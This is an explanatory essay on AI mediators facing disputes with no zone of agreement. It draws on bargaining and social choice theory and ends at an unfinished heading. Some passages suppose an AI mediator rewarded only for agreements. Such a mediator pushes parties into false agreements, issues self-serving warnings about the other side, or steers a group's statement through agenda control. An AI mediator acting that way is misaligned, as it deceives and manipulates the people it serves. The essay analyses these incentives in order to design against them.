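# How an AI mediator should behave when no compromise between the parties exists

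## What it means for no compromise to exist

Mediation is a way of settling disputes in which a third person helps the people involved reach their own agreement. Companies, families and governments use it, often because it costs less than going to court and lets them control the outcome. Software can now do some of this work. An AI mediator is an AI system that helps parties reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. The same kind of system can help a larger group, such as a town's residents or a committee's members, find a statement that all of them can accept.

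Some conflicts have no outcome that every party prefers to walking away. An AI mediator in such a conflict must tell the parties so, take a side, or keep searching. The right choice depends on what "no compromise exists" means. People use the phrase for at least four situations, and in some of them a compromise does exist.

### What a mediator does

The United Nations convention on mediated settlements, which opened for signature in Singapore in 2019, defines a mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution" on the parties. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, describes the process in its guide for parties. The mediator gathers information, identifies the issues, and asks what interests lie behind each side's stated position. The mediator and the parties then develop options and compare each one with what the parties could get elsewhere, such as by suing.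 If the parties settle, they record the terms in an agreement. They can also leave after the first meeting if they do not want to continue.

A facilitative mediator helps the parties talk, understand each other and devise options. An evaluative mediator also judges the merits of the dispute or proposes terms, which the parties may accept or reject.

An arbitrator is a third party whose decision binds the parties. WIPO notes that once they have agreed to arbitration, neither can withdraw alone. Each side therefore argues its case to the arbitrator instead of trying to persuade the other side, as it would in mediation. Some contracts combine the two in a procedure called med-arb, in which an arbitrator makes a binding decision if mediation fails. WIPO recommends allowing 60 or 90 days for the mediation before the arbitrator takes over.

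Advising one party is different from mediating. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* presents a framework by Jared Curhan of MIT and Jonathan Gratch of Vanderbilt. It places AI in front of a negotiator as an agent, beside the negotiator as a coach, behind the negotiator as support for the team, or between the parties as a mediator. An agent or a coach may properly tell its client to hold out for more, but a mediator who did so would be working for one side. The same language model can fill any of these roles, so its role depends on the instructions and authority that people give it.

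A chair keeps a discussion in order by deciding who speaks, on what subject, and when the group votes. A chair can do this well even if everyone still disagrees at the end. A mediator also works on the terms the parties might accept.

The problem takes a different form in each of the two settings where mediators work. In a dispute between parties, such as a divorce or a quarrel over a contract, any party can end the talks by refusing to make a deal. In group deliberation, the members usually stay in the group whatever happens, and the group may have a rule for deciding without unanimity. Under the same UN convention, for example, member states must first make every effort to reach consensus on an amendment to the convention, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can adopt it. An AI system in this setting often drafts a group statement meant to express what all the members can accept, and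 a failure to reach consensus need not stop the group from acting.

### A house sale with no possible price

Suppose that a buyer will pay at most $225,000 for a house and the seller wants at least $240,000. Each limit depends on the party's outside option, which is the best it can get without an agreement. Negotiation handbooks call this the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The seller might have a firm offer of $240,000 from somebody else, and the buyer might be able to get a similar house nearby on terms that make this one worth no more than $225,000 to them. The outside option sets a party's reservation value, the worst deal it would still prefer to that option.

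The zone of possible agreement is the set of all deals that every party prefers to its outside option. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026), a benchmark that tests how well language models negotiate, defines it formally. A deal ω is in the zone when u<sub>i</sub>(ω) > b<sub>i</sub> for every party i, where u<sub>i</sub>(ω) is the value of the deal to party i and b<sub>i</sub> is the value of that party's outside option. The inequality is strict because a party who gains nothing from a deal may well prefer to avoid the risk and effort of making it.

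In the house sale the zone is empty. At a price p the buyer gains 225,000 − p and the seller gains p − 240,000, which add up to −15,000 whatever p is. Changing the price only changes who bears the loss. At $232,500, the midpoint between the two limits that many people would call the compromise, each party is $7,500 worse off than if it had walked away.

In *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT teaching note, Rowe calls this a negative bargaining range and says no settlement will follow unless someone's reservation point changes. She suggests adding things to the deal that the two sides value differently. For example, a house seller may not care about the curtains or the lawn furniture, but getting them saves the buyer a lot of time when moving in.

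Suppose the second issue is early possession, and moving in a month early is worth $20,000 to the buyer and costs the seller $3,000. With early possession in the contract, the buyer will pay up to $245,000 and the seller will take anything above $243,000, so there is now a zone between those two prices. If early possession is worth only $10,000 to the buyer, the buyer's limit rises to $235,000, the seller still needs $243,000, and there is still no zone. Adding an issue creates a zone only if its value to one party exceeds its cost to the other by more than the original gap. The gap here is $15,000, and early possession yields a net gain of $17,000 in the first case and $7,000 in the second.

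Agents' fees can easily close a zone only $2,000 wide. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022), a review of research on failed talks, cites this effect of fees as one reason talks break down more often when paid agents negotiate. A $3,000 commission, due only if the sale goes through, would leave this buyer and seller with no price they could both accept.

Even the $10,000 version may still be resolvable. A conflict is irreducible if its zone of possible agreement stays empty after the parties have considered other issues, payments and new options, and this buyer and seller have considered only one issue so far. They might still make up $8,000 through the furniture, the repairs or the financing. No list of possible issues is ever complete, so a verdict that a conflict is irreducible is only as reliable as the search behind it. The verdict can also become outdated. If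 the seller's other offer fell through, for example, the seller's minimum price would drop. The mediator also sees only what the parties choose to say about their limits.

### Four situations that go by the same name

**No possible deal is better for everyone than walking away.** This is the empty zone, which Zhu and colleagues say can arise in two ways. Either every possible deal breaks some party's absolute requirement, or some deals meet all those requirements but none improves on every party's outside option. The house sale is an example of the second.

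The values in the formal definition above include everything a party cares about, not only price. Schweinsberg and colleagues point out that one or both sides may prefer no agreement even where their price limits overlap, for instance because a negotiator wants a reputation for toughness in later dealings. They call this an impasse despite a positive bargaining zone. Under the formal definition, harm to that reputation counts against the deal, and once it is included the zone may be empty. The two descriptions differ mainly in what they count, but a mediator who looks only at the prices will misread the case.

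**No option beats all the others in a group vote.** One majority of a committee may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so whatever the committee picks, a majority would prefer another option. Everyone may still prefer any of the options to no agreement. For example, if the options are three venues for a conference, all the members may prefer any of them to cancelling. Conversely, an option may win every vote and still leave a minority worse off than if the group had done nothing. A mediator who hears that a group "cannot agree" therefore needs to know whether its members lack an acceptable option or have several and no way to choose.

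**A party refuses to trade a value at all.** In *Site Purchase*, a test case built by Zhu and colleagues, a buyer wants a piece of land and insists on full freedom to use it, but the seller will sell only if the present use continues. Their price limits overlap, so a mediator who asked only about money would expect a deal, but no price would persuade the seller to give up the present use or the buyer to accept restrictions. In the formal model, a deal that requires either concession has a value of minus infinity.

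That is a stipulation, however. People's refusals are often narrower than they sound. Schweinsberg and colleagues discuss a 2007 study by Ginges, Atran, Medin and Shikaki, who asked people on both sides of a conflict over sacred values, among them Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees, to judge various peace offers. Adding money made matters worse, because people were insulted by the suggestion that they would sell a sacred value. Symbolic concessions that mattered to the other side were far more effective. A party who will not trade a value for money may still trade it for recognition, so an untradeable value does not by itself prove that the zone is empty.

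Sometimes a party wants something a mediator cannot provide, such as a legal precedent or public vindication. A confidential settlement can supply neither, and WIPO advises that mediation may not suit a party who seeks either one.

**Talks are merely stuck.** An impasse here means that talks have stopped moving, whether or not a deal is possible. The buyer and seller in the $20,000 version of the house sale will reach an impasse if they argue about price all afternoon and nobody mentions the moving date. To an onlooker, they would look just like the pair for whom no deal is possible.

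Impasses of this sort seem to be common. Schweinsberg and colleagues surveyed people about their most recent negotiation to end without agreement. Respondents reported that both sides had wanted that result in 17 per cent of cases, one side had forced it on the other in 39 per cent, and neither had wanted it in 44 per cent. These figures rest on one party's recollections and guesses about what the other wanted, and wanting a deal does not show that one was possible.

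Experiments give stronger evidence on this point because the experimenter sets the payoffs. In a 1996 study described in the same review, Ghosh gave negotiators a wide range of satisfactory deals and had them exchange offers by computer. When offers arrived immediately, 14 per cent of the negotiations ended in impasse, compared with 46 per cent when the computer delayed each offer by 45 seconds. The delay did not change what the parties could gain from a deal.

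### Three responses and two errors

A mediator who suspects that no compromise exists can tell the parties that their conflict is irreducible. In the $10,000 version of the house sale, the mediator would tell them that no change to the price or the moving date will produce an agreement, and that each would do better with its alternative to a deal. The parties then leave or take the matter to someone with the power to decide it.

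Taking a side means judging one party's position to be better, or pressing for terms that favour it. The mediator might tell the buyer that $243,000 is a fair price and urge the buyer to pay it. In a group, it might draft a statement around the majority's view, or apply a social choice rule, a method that turns individual rankings or votes into a group decision. An AI mediator can only recommend an outcome; if the parties agree in advance to be bound by its answer, it becomes an arbitrator. But even the prospect of a recommendation can affect the talks. The Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* reports a case in which a human mediator, Sankary, brought ChatGPT into a dispute, and the parties settled between themselves because they did not want to leave the matter to it. They asked what figure it had recommended only after they had signed.

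The remaining response is to keep searching for a compromise by asking about further issues, looking for outside money, proposing a pause or questioning whether a stated limit is real. Most mediators would try this before declaring the conflict irreducible, so in practice they are often deciding when to stop.

A false agreement is one that is reported or signed even though some party does not agree with it or would be better off with no deal. The sale at $232,500 would be one, and so would a group statement announcing a consensus that several members do not share. A missed agreement occurs when talks end without a deal although one was possible. The Program on Negotiation's *How to Find the ZOPA in Business Negotiations* calls both mistakes surprisingly common. It attributes false agreements to hidden information, reluctance to waste the effort already spent, and the wish to keep a relationship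 friendly. It attributes missed agreements to the belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss, which keeps negotiators from looking for trades like the one over the moving date.

People's attraction to agreement for its own sake is well documented. In *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion*, Tuncel, Mislin and colleagues (2016) found that people chose an option that was bad for them more often when it was labeled "Agreement" than when it was labeled "Option A". They also avoided a good option more often when it was labeled "Impasse", and the aversion to impasse was the stronger motive. *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* describes two experiments with a property sale in which the best outcome was no deal. Teams of two or three were more likely than individuals to walk away.

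Instructions can also affect how often negotiations end in impasse. Schweinsberg and colleagues cite a pair of studies by Gelfand and others. In the first, 29 per cent of negotiations ended in impasse. In the second, the researchers told participants that their goal was an agreement worth as many points as possible, with a minimum score, and the rate fell to about 1 per cent. This shows how much the result can depend on what people think they are there to do, though it doesn't show that the extra agreements were bad. The developer of an AI mediator also has to write an instruction that tells it what it is there to do.

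Both errors are hard to detect afterwards, because a false agreement is recorded as a success and a missed agreement looks the same as a conflict that nobody could have settled.

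## What bargaining theory says about impossible deals

Bargaining theory uses mathematical models to study how parties divide something between them or fail to agree. It shows in which kinds of dispute a deal must exist and how often sensible people would miss one, but it cannot determine whether two particular people have a deal available. It also shows that caring only about reaching agreement can make a mediator worse at reaching it.

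### When a deal must exist

The house sale had no possible price because each party had a better option elsewhere. In many other disputes, the outside option is to fight over the same thing, as when a builder and a client go to court over an unpaid bill and use up some of the money in the process. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, a deal always exists in a contest of this kind. The paper is about war between states, but its argument works for any fight that uses up some of what the parties could divide.

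Suppose parties A and B dispute something worth 1, and let x be the share that goes to A. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything otherwise, but fighting reduces A's payoff by c<sub>A</sub> and B's by c<sub>B</sub>. A's expected payoff from fighting is p − c<sub>A</sub>, so A prefers a settlement if x is larger than that. B's is 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>, so B prefers a settlement if 1 − x is larger than that, which means x is below p + c<sub>B</sub>. Both therefore prefer a settlement to fighting if x is between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>, the total reduction in their payoffs from fighting.

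In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both gain from any split that gives each player between $30 and $70. The same reasoning applies to a lawsuit in which the plaintiff has a 60 per cent chance of winning $100,000 and each side would spend $15,000 on the trial. The plaintiff should accept anything above $45,000, and the defendant should pay anything below $75,000. If the plaintiff's chance were 80 per cent, the range would move up to between $65,000 and $95,000, but it would still be $30,000 wide.

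Fearon assumes that there is one true probability of victory, even if the parties estimate it differently, and that neither party likes gambling for its own sake. His argument also requires that the prize be divisible and that neither party enjoy the fight. The last condition can fail in court, where some plaintiffs want a public verdict more than the money.

A mediator can use this result by asking where the parties' outside options come from. If the alternative to a deal is a wasteful contest over the same thing, the mediator should be somewhat suspicious of a claim that no deal is possible. If the alternatives lie elsewhere, like the house seller's other offer, there may be no deal that both parties would accept. This conclusion doesn't depend on the mediator's motives, because Fearon's model has no mediator and covers only which deals are available.

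### Why talks fail when a deal exists

Fearon then asks what could stop rational parties from settling inside the range, and finds private information, commitment problems and indivisible issues.

Private information matters because each side's limit depends on its own estimate of its chances. Suppose the plaintiff in the lawsuit puts their own chance of winning at 85 per cent, and the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 50 per cent. The plaintiff now wants more than $70,000, and the defendant will pay less than $65,000. In general, no deal is acceptable to both sides when the sum of their estimates of their own chances exceeds 1 by at least the total cost of fighting, as a share of the prize. Here the sum exceeds 1 by 0.35, and the costs are 0.30.

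Fearon argues that the parties may fail to reconcile their estimates by comparing evidence, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. A party that seems stronger gets better terms, so the other side discounts what it says. A mediator who gives both sides a frank view of the merits might bring their estimates closer together and reopen the range of deals both would accept, if they believe the mediator.

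A commitment problem arises when both parties would like the deal but one of them would later have a reason to break it. Fearon's main case is a rising power facing a declining one. The rising power would promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will bind it once it is strong, so the declining power may attack now. In a commercial dispute, a court can usually enforce the settlement, so the problem is smaller. It can still appear between former business partners, or between parents, who must cooperate for years over matters no court will supervise. More talk about terms will not help them much. They need a guarantee, or a deal in which each step is safe for both sides even if the next one never happens.

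In Fearon's account, indivisible issues come closest to making a conflict impossible to settle. For example, only one prince can sit on a throne. If the prize in the $100 example must go whole to one player, the loser gets nothing and would rather fight, since fighting is worth $30, so neither of the two possible settlements is acceptable to both players.

A side payment solves this, because if A takes the prize and pays B between $30 and $70, both do better than by fighting. A lottery also works and requires no payment. If A receives the prize with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, each player's expected gain is above $30. A coin toss gives each an expected $50. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses reportedly used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families, and that states once bought and sold territory to settle their claims, as when the United States bought Louisiana and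 Alaska. Taking turns can also create outcomes in between.

The lottery's weakness is that the loser of the toss gets nothing and could still get $30 by fighting. The parties therefore need a way to make the result binding before the toss, which turns the problem of indivisibility into a commitment problem. Payments have a different weakness. When the value at stake is sacred, the offer of money can itself harden a refusal.

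Fearon finds indivisibility the least convincing of the three explanations. Most disputes involve several matters at once, and when leaders cannot divide something, the obstacle is usually domestic politics. In 1870, for example, nobody proposed that two candidates for the Spanish throne reign in alternate years, because the public would not have accepted it. Similarly, if a party to a mediation says that something cannot be split, the mediator can ask whether the obstacle is the thing itself or someone outside the negotiation.

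### Hidden limits and missed deals

Private information is the only one of these obstacles that no procedure can fully remove. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved this for the simplest kind of sale, in which a seller owns one object and a buyer may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only how likely each possible value is for the other. Both are risk-neutral, and their values are independent. Each party's value can fall anywhere within an interval, and the two intervals overlap, so neither party can be sure that a deal exists.

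Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can meet four desirable conditions at once: honesty is each party's best policy, neither party expects to lose by taking part, no outside money is needed, and a sale happens exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. Their proof covers every form of haggling because of the revelation principle. For any bargaining game, one can imagine a broker who hears each party's limit in private and then makes the moves that party would have made. If those moves were in the party's interest, so is telling the broker the truth. It is therefore enough to show that no such broker can meet all four conditions. The result also applies to an AI mediator whose proposals the parties are free to refuse.

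Suppose that the buyer's and the seller's limits for a house are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000. A buyer willing to pay $280,000 would gain by claiming a lower limit, so a procedure that elicits honest answers must leave that buyer at least as much as the lie would earn. This averages $16,667 across all possible buyers, and sellers must receive the same. But the average gain from trade is only $16,667 for the buyer and seller combined, counting pairs with no possible deal as zero. The shortfall is $16,667 per negotiation, which matches the smallest outside subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate for this case.

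Without a subsidy, some deals must go unmade. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a rule under which both parties submit sealed offers. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, the sale goes through at the average of the two, and otherwise there is no sale. Put $200,000 at 0 on a scale and $300,000 at 1, and let v<sub>s</sub> and v<sub>b</sub> be the seller's and buyer's true limits. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, they offer:

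- seller: (2/3)v<sub>s</sub> + 1/4
- buyer: (2/3)v<sub>b</sub> + 1/12

The buyer's formula comes from weighing two effects of raising an offer b slightly. The buyer wins a few more sales, each worth v<sub>b</sub> − b, but pays half of the increase on every sale the buyer would have won anyway. Sellers who follow their own formula ask for at least 1/4, so those sales come from sellers asking between 1/4 and b. The two effects balance when v<sub>b</sub> − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives b = (2/3)v<sub>b</sub> + 1/12. The seller's formula follows in the same way.

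With these offers, a sale happens only if v<sub>b</sub> − v<sub>s</sub> is at least 1/4, which means the buyer's limit must exceed the seller's by at least $25,000. In the version of the house sale where early possession raised the buyer's limit to $245,000 and the seller's to $243,000, the seller would ask for about $253,700 and the buyer would offer about $238,300. So no sale would happen, although a price of $244,000 would suit them both.

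Out of every 32 pairs of buyer and seller, on average 16 have a possible deal, and nine of those reach it. The other seven fail, as do the 16 pairs with no possible deal, so about 30 per cent of failed talks (7 of 23) had a possible deal. The missed deals are mostly small, worth about $11,900 on average against $50,000 for the completed ones, so the parties still collect 84 per cent of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure lets the parties collect more when their valuations are uniformly distributed.

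Under these assumptions, a mediator rewarded for the number of agreements cannot close more deals than one rewarded for the size of the gains. In the uniform case, Myerson and Satterthwaite's conditions require that, among the pairs that trade, the buyer's limit exceed the seller's by an average of at least half the scale. To reach as many agreements as possible, a mediator would admit the pairs with the largest gaps first and continue until the average fell to half, which happens when the last pair admitted has a gap of exactly one quarter of the scale. Either mediator can therefore reach at most 9 agreements in 32. A mediator that reports more has outside money, has pairs with better odds, or has got a party to sign with a false belief about what the deal was worth.

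The theorem depends on its assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile sale, because there are no values between 1 and 3 that either party could pretend to have. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can also trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth strongly enough affects what they are willing to pay, and that realistic degrees of risk aversion can suffice. A homeowner selling their only large asset is probably closer to this case than to the risk-neutral traders in Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 model.

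A mediator can also do fairly well with a simple procedure. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) considers a single price, set in advance, that the parties can only accept or refuse. If the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, a well-chosen price secures at least half of the possible gains. In the uniform house example, a price of $250,000 secures three-quarters of them. The parties have no reason to lie, because their answers cannot change the price. A mediator could offer such a price to each party privately and reveal only whether both accepted.

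Adding issues can create a deal where none existed, but it may not help the parties find it. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) extends the theorem to two different assets. If one party owns both and they are worth more together than apart, efficient trade is again impossible, since the only sensible outcomes are that one party or the other has the pair. If each party owns one, efficient trade becomes possible, because each would pay a lot to complete the set. Two firms that each hold one of two complementary patents are thus better placed than a firm trying to buy both from a single owner. The pattern reverses for assets that partly replace each other, where trade can be efficient only when one party starts with both. This last result relies partly on assets that can be a burden to hold, such as patents with maintenance fees, so it does not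 cover every bundle.

### What an impasse reveals, and when to stop

In the house example a deal exists in half of all pairs before the talks begin, and in 30 per cent of those that fail. An impasse is therefore evidence that no deal exists, but not strong evidence. How strong it is depends on how good the search was. If the chance of a deal is q beforehand, and the talks would find an existing deal with probability f, then after a failure the chance that one exists is

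q(1 − f) / (1 − qf).

The sealed offers find 9/16 of the possible deals, so f = 9/16, and with q = 1/2 the result is 7/23. Failure would prove that no deal existed if the talks were certain to find any deal (f = 1), but it would not change the probability that one existed if they never found any (f = 0).

The same formula gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the chance that a deal exists is 0.5 at the start, each round of mediation finds an existing deal with probability 0.4, a deal is worth $10,000 to the parties together, and each round costs them $1,000. The expected gain from the next round is the current chance that a deal exists times 0.4 times $10,000.

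| Failed rounds so far | Chance that a deal exists | Expected gain of the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $2,000 |
| 1 | 37.5% | $1,500 |
| 2 | 26.5% | $1,059 |
| 3 | 17.8% | $711 |

After three failed rounds, the expected benefit of a fourth is too small to justify holding it, so the mediator stops. Considering later rounds as well would not change this decision, because each failure makes all of them less promising too.

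When the mediator stops, there is still a nearly 18 per cent chance that a deal exists. Stopping is the right decision, but "no deal is possible" would be false in more than one case in six. The mediator can truthfully tell the parties that three rounds have produced no deal and that a fourth is unlikely to repay its cost. This is a weaker claim than irreducibility, and it leaves the parties free to pay for another round if they think the mediator has misjudged the odds.

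The stopping point depends heavily on the numbers assumed. If a deal were worth $50,000, the mediator should continue until six rounds had failed. If the chance of a deal were 90 per cent at the start, as it might be in a lawsuit where trial costs leave a wide range of possible settlements, the mediator should continue until seven rounds had failed, even for a $10,000 deal. An AI mediator may lower the cost of a round. At $50 a round, it should continue until nine rounds have failed, though the cost of a round includes the parties' own time, which they still spend when the mediator is software.

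The rule also assumes that the mediator looks for a deal somewhere new in each round. A mediator who asks about price three times is unlikely to learn anything in the second and third rounds that the first didn't reveal. That is a reason to stop asking about price, but not to announce that no deal exists, because the repeated rounds barely change the estimated chance of one.

A mediator rewarded only for agreements would apply the rule badly. If it bears none of the $1,000, it has no reason to stop, and if it is also rewarded for false agreements, its incentive to produce one will be strongest in the later rounds. Walking away is simpler for a negotiator, which at least knows its own limits. Zhu and colleagues admitted to their benchmark only models that reliably walked away in a case with no possible deal. A mediator, however, has to estimate both sides' limits from what they choose to reveal.

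### Whether the parties believe the mediator

Besides searching for a deal, mediators try to change what the parties believe, for example by telling the plaintiff that the defendant will not pay more than $50,000. Kydd (2002), in *Which Side Are You On?*, concluded that such a statement is not credible from a mediator who wants only to avoid a breakdown, but may be credible from one who leans towards the party hearing it.

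In Kydd's model, party A decides how much to demand from party B without knowing how much B wants to avoid a fight. The mediator has some independent evidence about this and reports to A. If A hears that B is ready to fight, A demands less, which makes a fight less likely. A mediator who cares only about peace therefore has a reason to say that B is ready to fight whatever the evidence shows. A understands this and ignores the report, even when it is true.

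In Kydd's illustrative example, the mediator has a strong incentive to lie. A holds 60 per cent of a disputed territory and would win a war with probability 0.4, and the mediator's evidence is right 60 per cent of the time. Suppose the evidence suggests that B is reluctant to fight. If the mediator reports this and A believes it, A demands 50 per cent of the territory, and the mediator would put the chance of war at 20 per cent. If the mediator instead tells A that B is ready to fight, A demands about 42 per cent and the chance falls to 3 per cent. The mediator would have reason to be honest only if, besides wanting peace, it valued A's share between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as much as A does. Above that range, it would urge A to demand too much.

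Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's military ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and Galtieri did not believe him. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, to accept NATO's terms over Kosovo. Russia was known to favour Serbia, so its warning of a ground invasion was credible. Two cases cannot establish the theory, and the bombing of Serbia, which had lasted more than two months by June 1999, may also have influenced Milosevic.

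Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, replied that Kydd's unbiased mediator is an extreme type that cares only whether there is a settlement, not what its terms are. An impartial mediator can prefer terms between the two sides' favoured settlements, and would then be worse off if a false warning led one side to concede too much. Rauchhaus's model predicts that impartial mediators will generally outperform biased ones, and a statistical analysis of international disputes supported this. The evidence is limited because the data set ranks a third party's bias on a five-point scale, based partly on past relations with the disputants, and because mediators do not enter disputes at random.

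Kydd and Rauchhaus disagree less than it seems, because both find a problem with a mediator whose only concern is to avoid a breakdown. An AI mediator rewarded for every agreement, whatever its terms, closely fits that description. It gains whenever a party lowers its demands, so a party who knows how the mediator was trained has good reason to disregard its warnings about the other side. Making the mediator favour one party would restore some of its credibility with that party, but few users would accept a biased mediator. Rauchhaus's version suggests also rewarding the mediator for how good the terms are for both sides.

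Reputation might also keep a mediator honest. Kydd allows for this but notes that a false warning is hard to detect, because if A lowers its demand and B accepts, nobody learns whether B would have accepted a higher one. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue that mediators from democracies are more credible because a free press is more likely to expose their deceptions. A developer can check an AI mediator more directly by running it on simulated disputes in which both sides' limits are known and counting how often its warnings are true.

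Kydd also sets aside a case common in ordinary mediation, in which both parties are uncertain about an outside fact, such as what a repair will cost. A neutral expert can inform them there without any of these difficulties.

### Why the best mediator lets some talks fail

Kydd's mediator has its own sources of information. Most mediators have to rely on what the parties tell them in private, and the parties may bluff. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, worked out what a mediator should do to get honest answers. They found that the best mediator must commit in advance to giving up in some cases, including some where a deal exists.

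The setting resembles Fearon's. Two parties dispute $100, and a fight would shrink it to $80. Each party is strong with probability 0.6 and weak otherwise, and knows only its own type. If two parties of the same type fight, each expects $40. If a strong party fights a weak one, the strong party expects $70 and the weak one $10. Because fighting destroys $20, some division is always better for both than a fight. But a strong party that doesn't know the other's type expects $52 from fighting, so it refuses an even split.

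The mediator hears each party's type in private and then makes a proposal that either can reject. Hörner and colleagues' formulas give this policy for these numbers:

| What the parties report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes $50 each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes $70 for the strong party and $30 for the weak one two times in three, and $50 each otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes $50 each four times in nine, and quits otherwise |

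Because the mediator sometimes quits, a weak party gains nothing by lying about its strength. If it tells the truth, it expects $42. If it claims to be strong, it gets better terms against a weak opponent but risks a fight with a strong one that would leave it with $10, so it still expects $42. If the mediator instead always proposed an even split when both parties claimed to be strong, a weak party that lied would expect about $55. Every weak party would then claim to be strong, and the mediator would learn nothing from its private meetings.

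Confidentiality keeps strong parties willing to settle. A strong party offered $50 cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. Under the mediator's policy, the chance that the opponent is weak is one in three, so fighting is worth exactly $50 on average and the party can accept the offer. If the offer revealed that the opponent was weak, the party would reject it and fight for $70.

Under this policy, 80 per cent of disputes end peacefully. The other 20 per cent are all between two strong parties who would each have gained $10 from an even split. These are what this report calls missed agreements, and the mediator causes them on purpose. When the parties talk directly, without a mediator to keep their confidences, at most 70 per cent of disputes end peacefully under the simple protocol that Hörner and colleagues study. An arbitrator would also reach 80 per cent, so in this model the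 power to impose terms does not increase the share of disputes that end peacefully.

All of this depends on the parties believing that the mediator will quit. Once both parties have claimed to be strong, an even split would suit them both, and the mediator will be tempted to propose it. Hörner and colleagues show that a mediator who cannot resist may do no better than direct talks. They also assume that the mediator is unbiased, has no money to offer and knows only what the parties tell it. The type of secret matters too. They note that private meetings have no advantage over direct talks in earlier models by Fey and Ramsay, where each party's secret is its cost of fighting rather than its chance of winning. The house sale is closer to those models, since a buyer's limit does not change what the house is worth to the seller.

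Whether the result carries over to a mediator rewarded for agreements depends on how the reward works. The mediator in this model also tries to minimise breakdowns, but across all the disputes it might face, knowing that the parties will adjust to its policy. An AI mediator trained to minimise that total, with parties who learn how it behaves, would have a reason to quit sometimes. If its developer instead rewarded each agreement separately, against parties whose behaviour never changed, it would learn to propose the even split every time. The problem would appear only after deployment, when weak parties discovered that they could claim to be strong without risk. An AI mediator may be better able to commit to quitting than a human, who can only promise to walk out, because its developer can fix its policy in advance and publish it.

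## What the impossibility results of social choice theory imply

Bargaining theory assumes that each party can refuse a deal. A group that has to act together, such as a committee or a town council, usually cannot give every member that power, so it needs a social choice rule. Social choice theory studies these rules mathematically. Its most famous results are impossibility theorems, which prove that no rule can have certain desirable properties all at once. The theorems give an AI mediator reason to be careful before it calls any outcome the group's choice, but people sometimes wrongly conclude from them that a divided group has no fair compromise.

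### A vote in which every option loses

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have to choose a city for a conference, and they rank three cities as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Athens | Bergen | Cork |
| Ben | Bergen | Cork | Athens |
| Chloe | Cork | Athens | Bergen |

Athens beats Bergen by two votes to one, because Ana and Chloe prefer it. Bergen beats Cork because Ana and Ben prefer it, and Cork beats Athens because Ben and Chloe prefer it. Whichever city the group picks, two members would both rather go to the same other city. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

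If all three members would rather meet in any of these cities than cancel, every city is in the zone of possible agreement, and the group only needs a way to choose one.

Three people can rank three options in 216 ways, leaving out ties, and 12 of these (about 6 per cent) produce a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that cycles become more common as people and options are added if every combination of rankings is equally likely. Even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer.

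### Why neither the agenda nor the rule is neutral

The group could still decide by voting between two cities and then between the winner and the third, but the order of the votes would determine the result. If the group starts with Athens against Bergen, Athens wins and then loses to Cork. If it starts with Bergen against Cork, the final choice is Athens, and if it starts with Cork against Athens, the final choice is Bergen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) calls this path dependence.

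In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey modeled majority voting on options that differ in more than one respect, with each voter preferring options closer to their own ideal. He proved that a chair can find a series of majority votes that leads from any option to any other, unless some option beats or ties with all the others.

Dividing money shows how this can happen. Suppose the three members start with $30,000 each from a grant, and Chloe controls the agenda. She first proposes nothing for Ana and $45,000 each for Ben and herself, and both of them vote for it. She then proposes $1,000 for Ana, nothing for Ben and $89,000 for herself. Ana and Chloe both gain, so that proposal passes too. Her plan works only if Ben fails to look ahead and nobody else can make a proposal.

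An AI mediator that keeps redrafting a group statement, and adopts each new version that a majority prefers, controls the agenda in the same way. It could lead the group far from the first draft without misreporting any votes. One safeguard is to have the group vote between the final version and the first. In the grant example, Ana and Ben would both vote to return to equal shares.

The voting rule matters as well as the order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 per cent of voters rank X first, Y second and Z third. Another 33 per cent rank them Y, Z, X, and the last 33 per cent rank them Z, Y, X. If the group counts only first choices, X wins, although 66 per cent of voters put it last. If the group votes on the options in pairs, Y beats both others.

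*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) compared ten ways of producing a single group statement on a platform where AI agents deliberate for their users. No method was best at both reflecting the agents' views and giving policymakers something they could act on. The evidence is thin, since two language models judged the statements and the test covered only ten deliberations. But it suggests that a developer who picks a method also decides what kind of statement a group will get.

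### Four impossibility results

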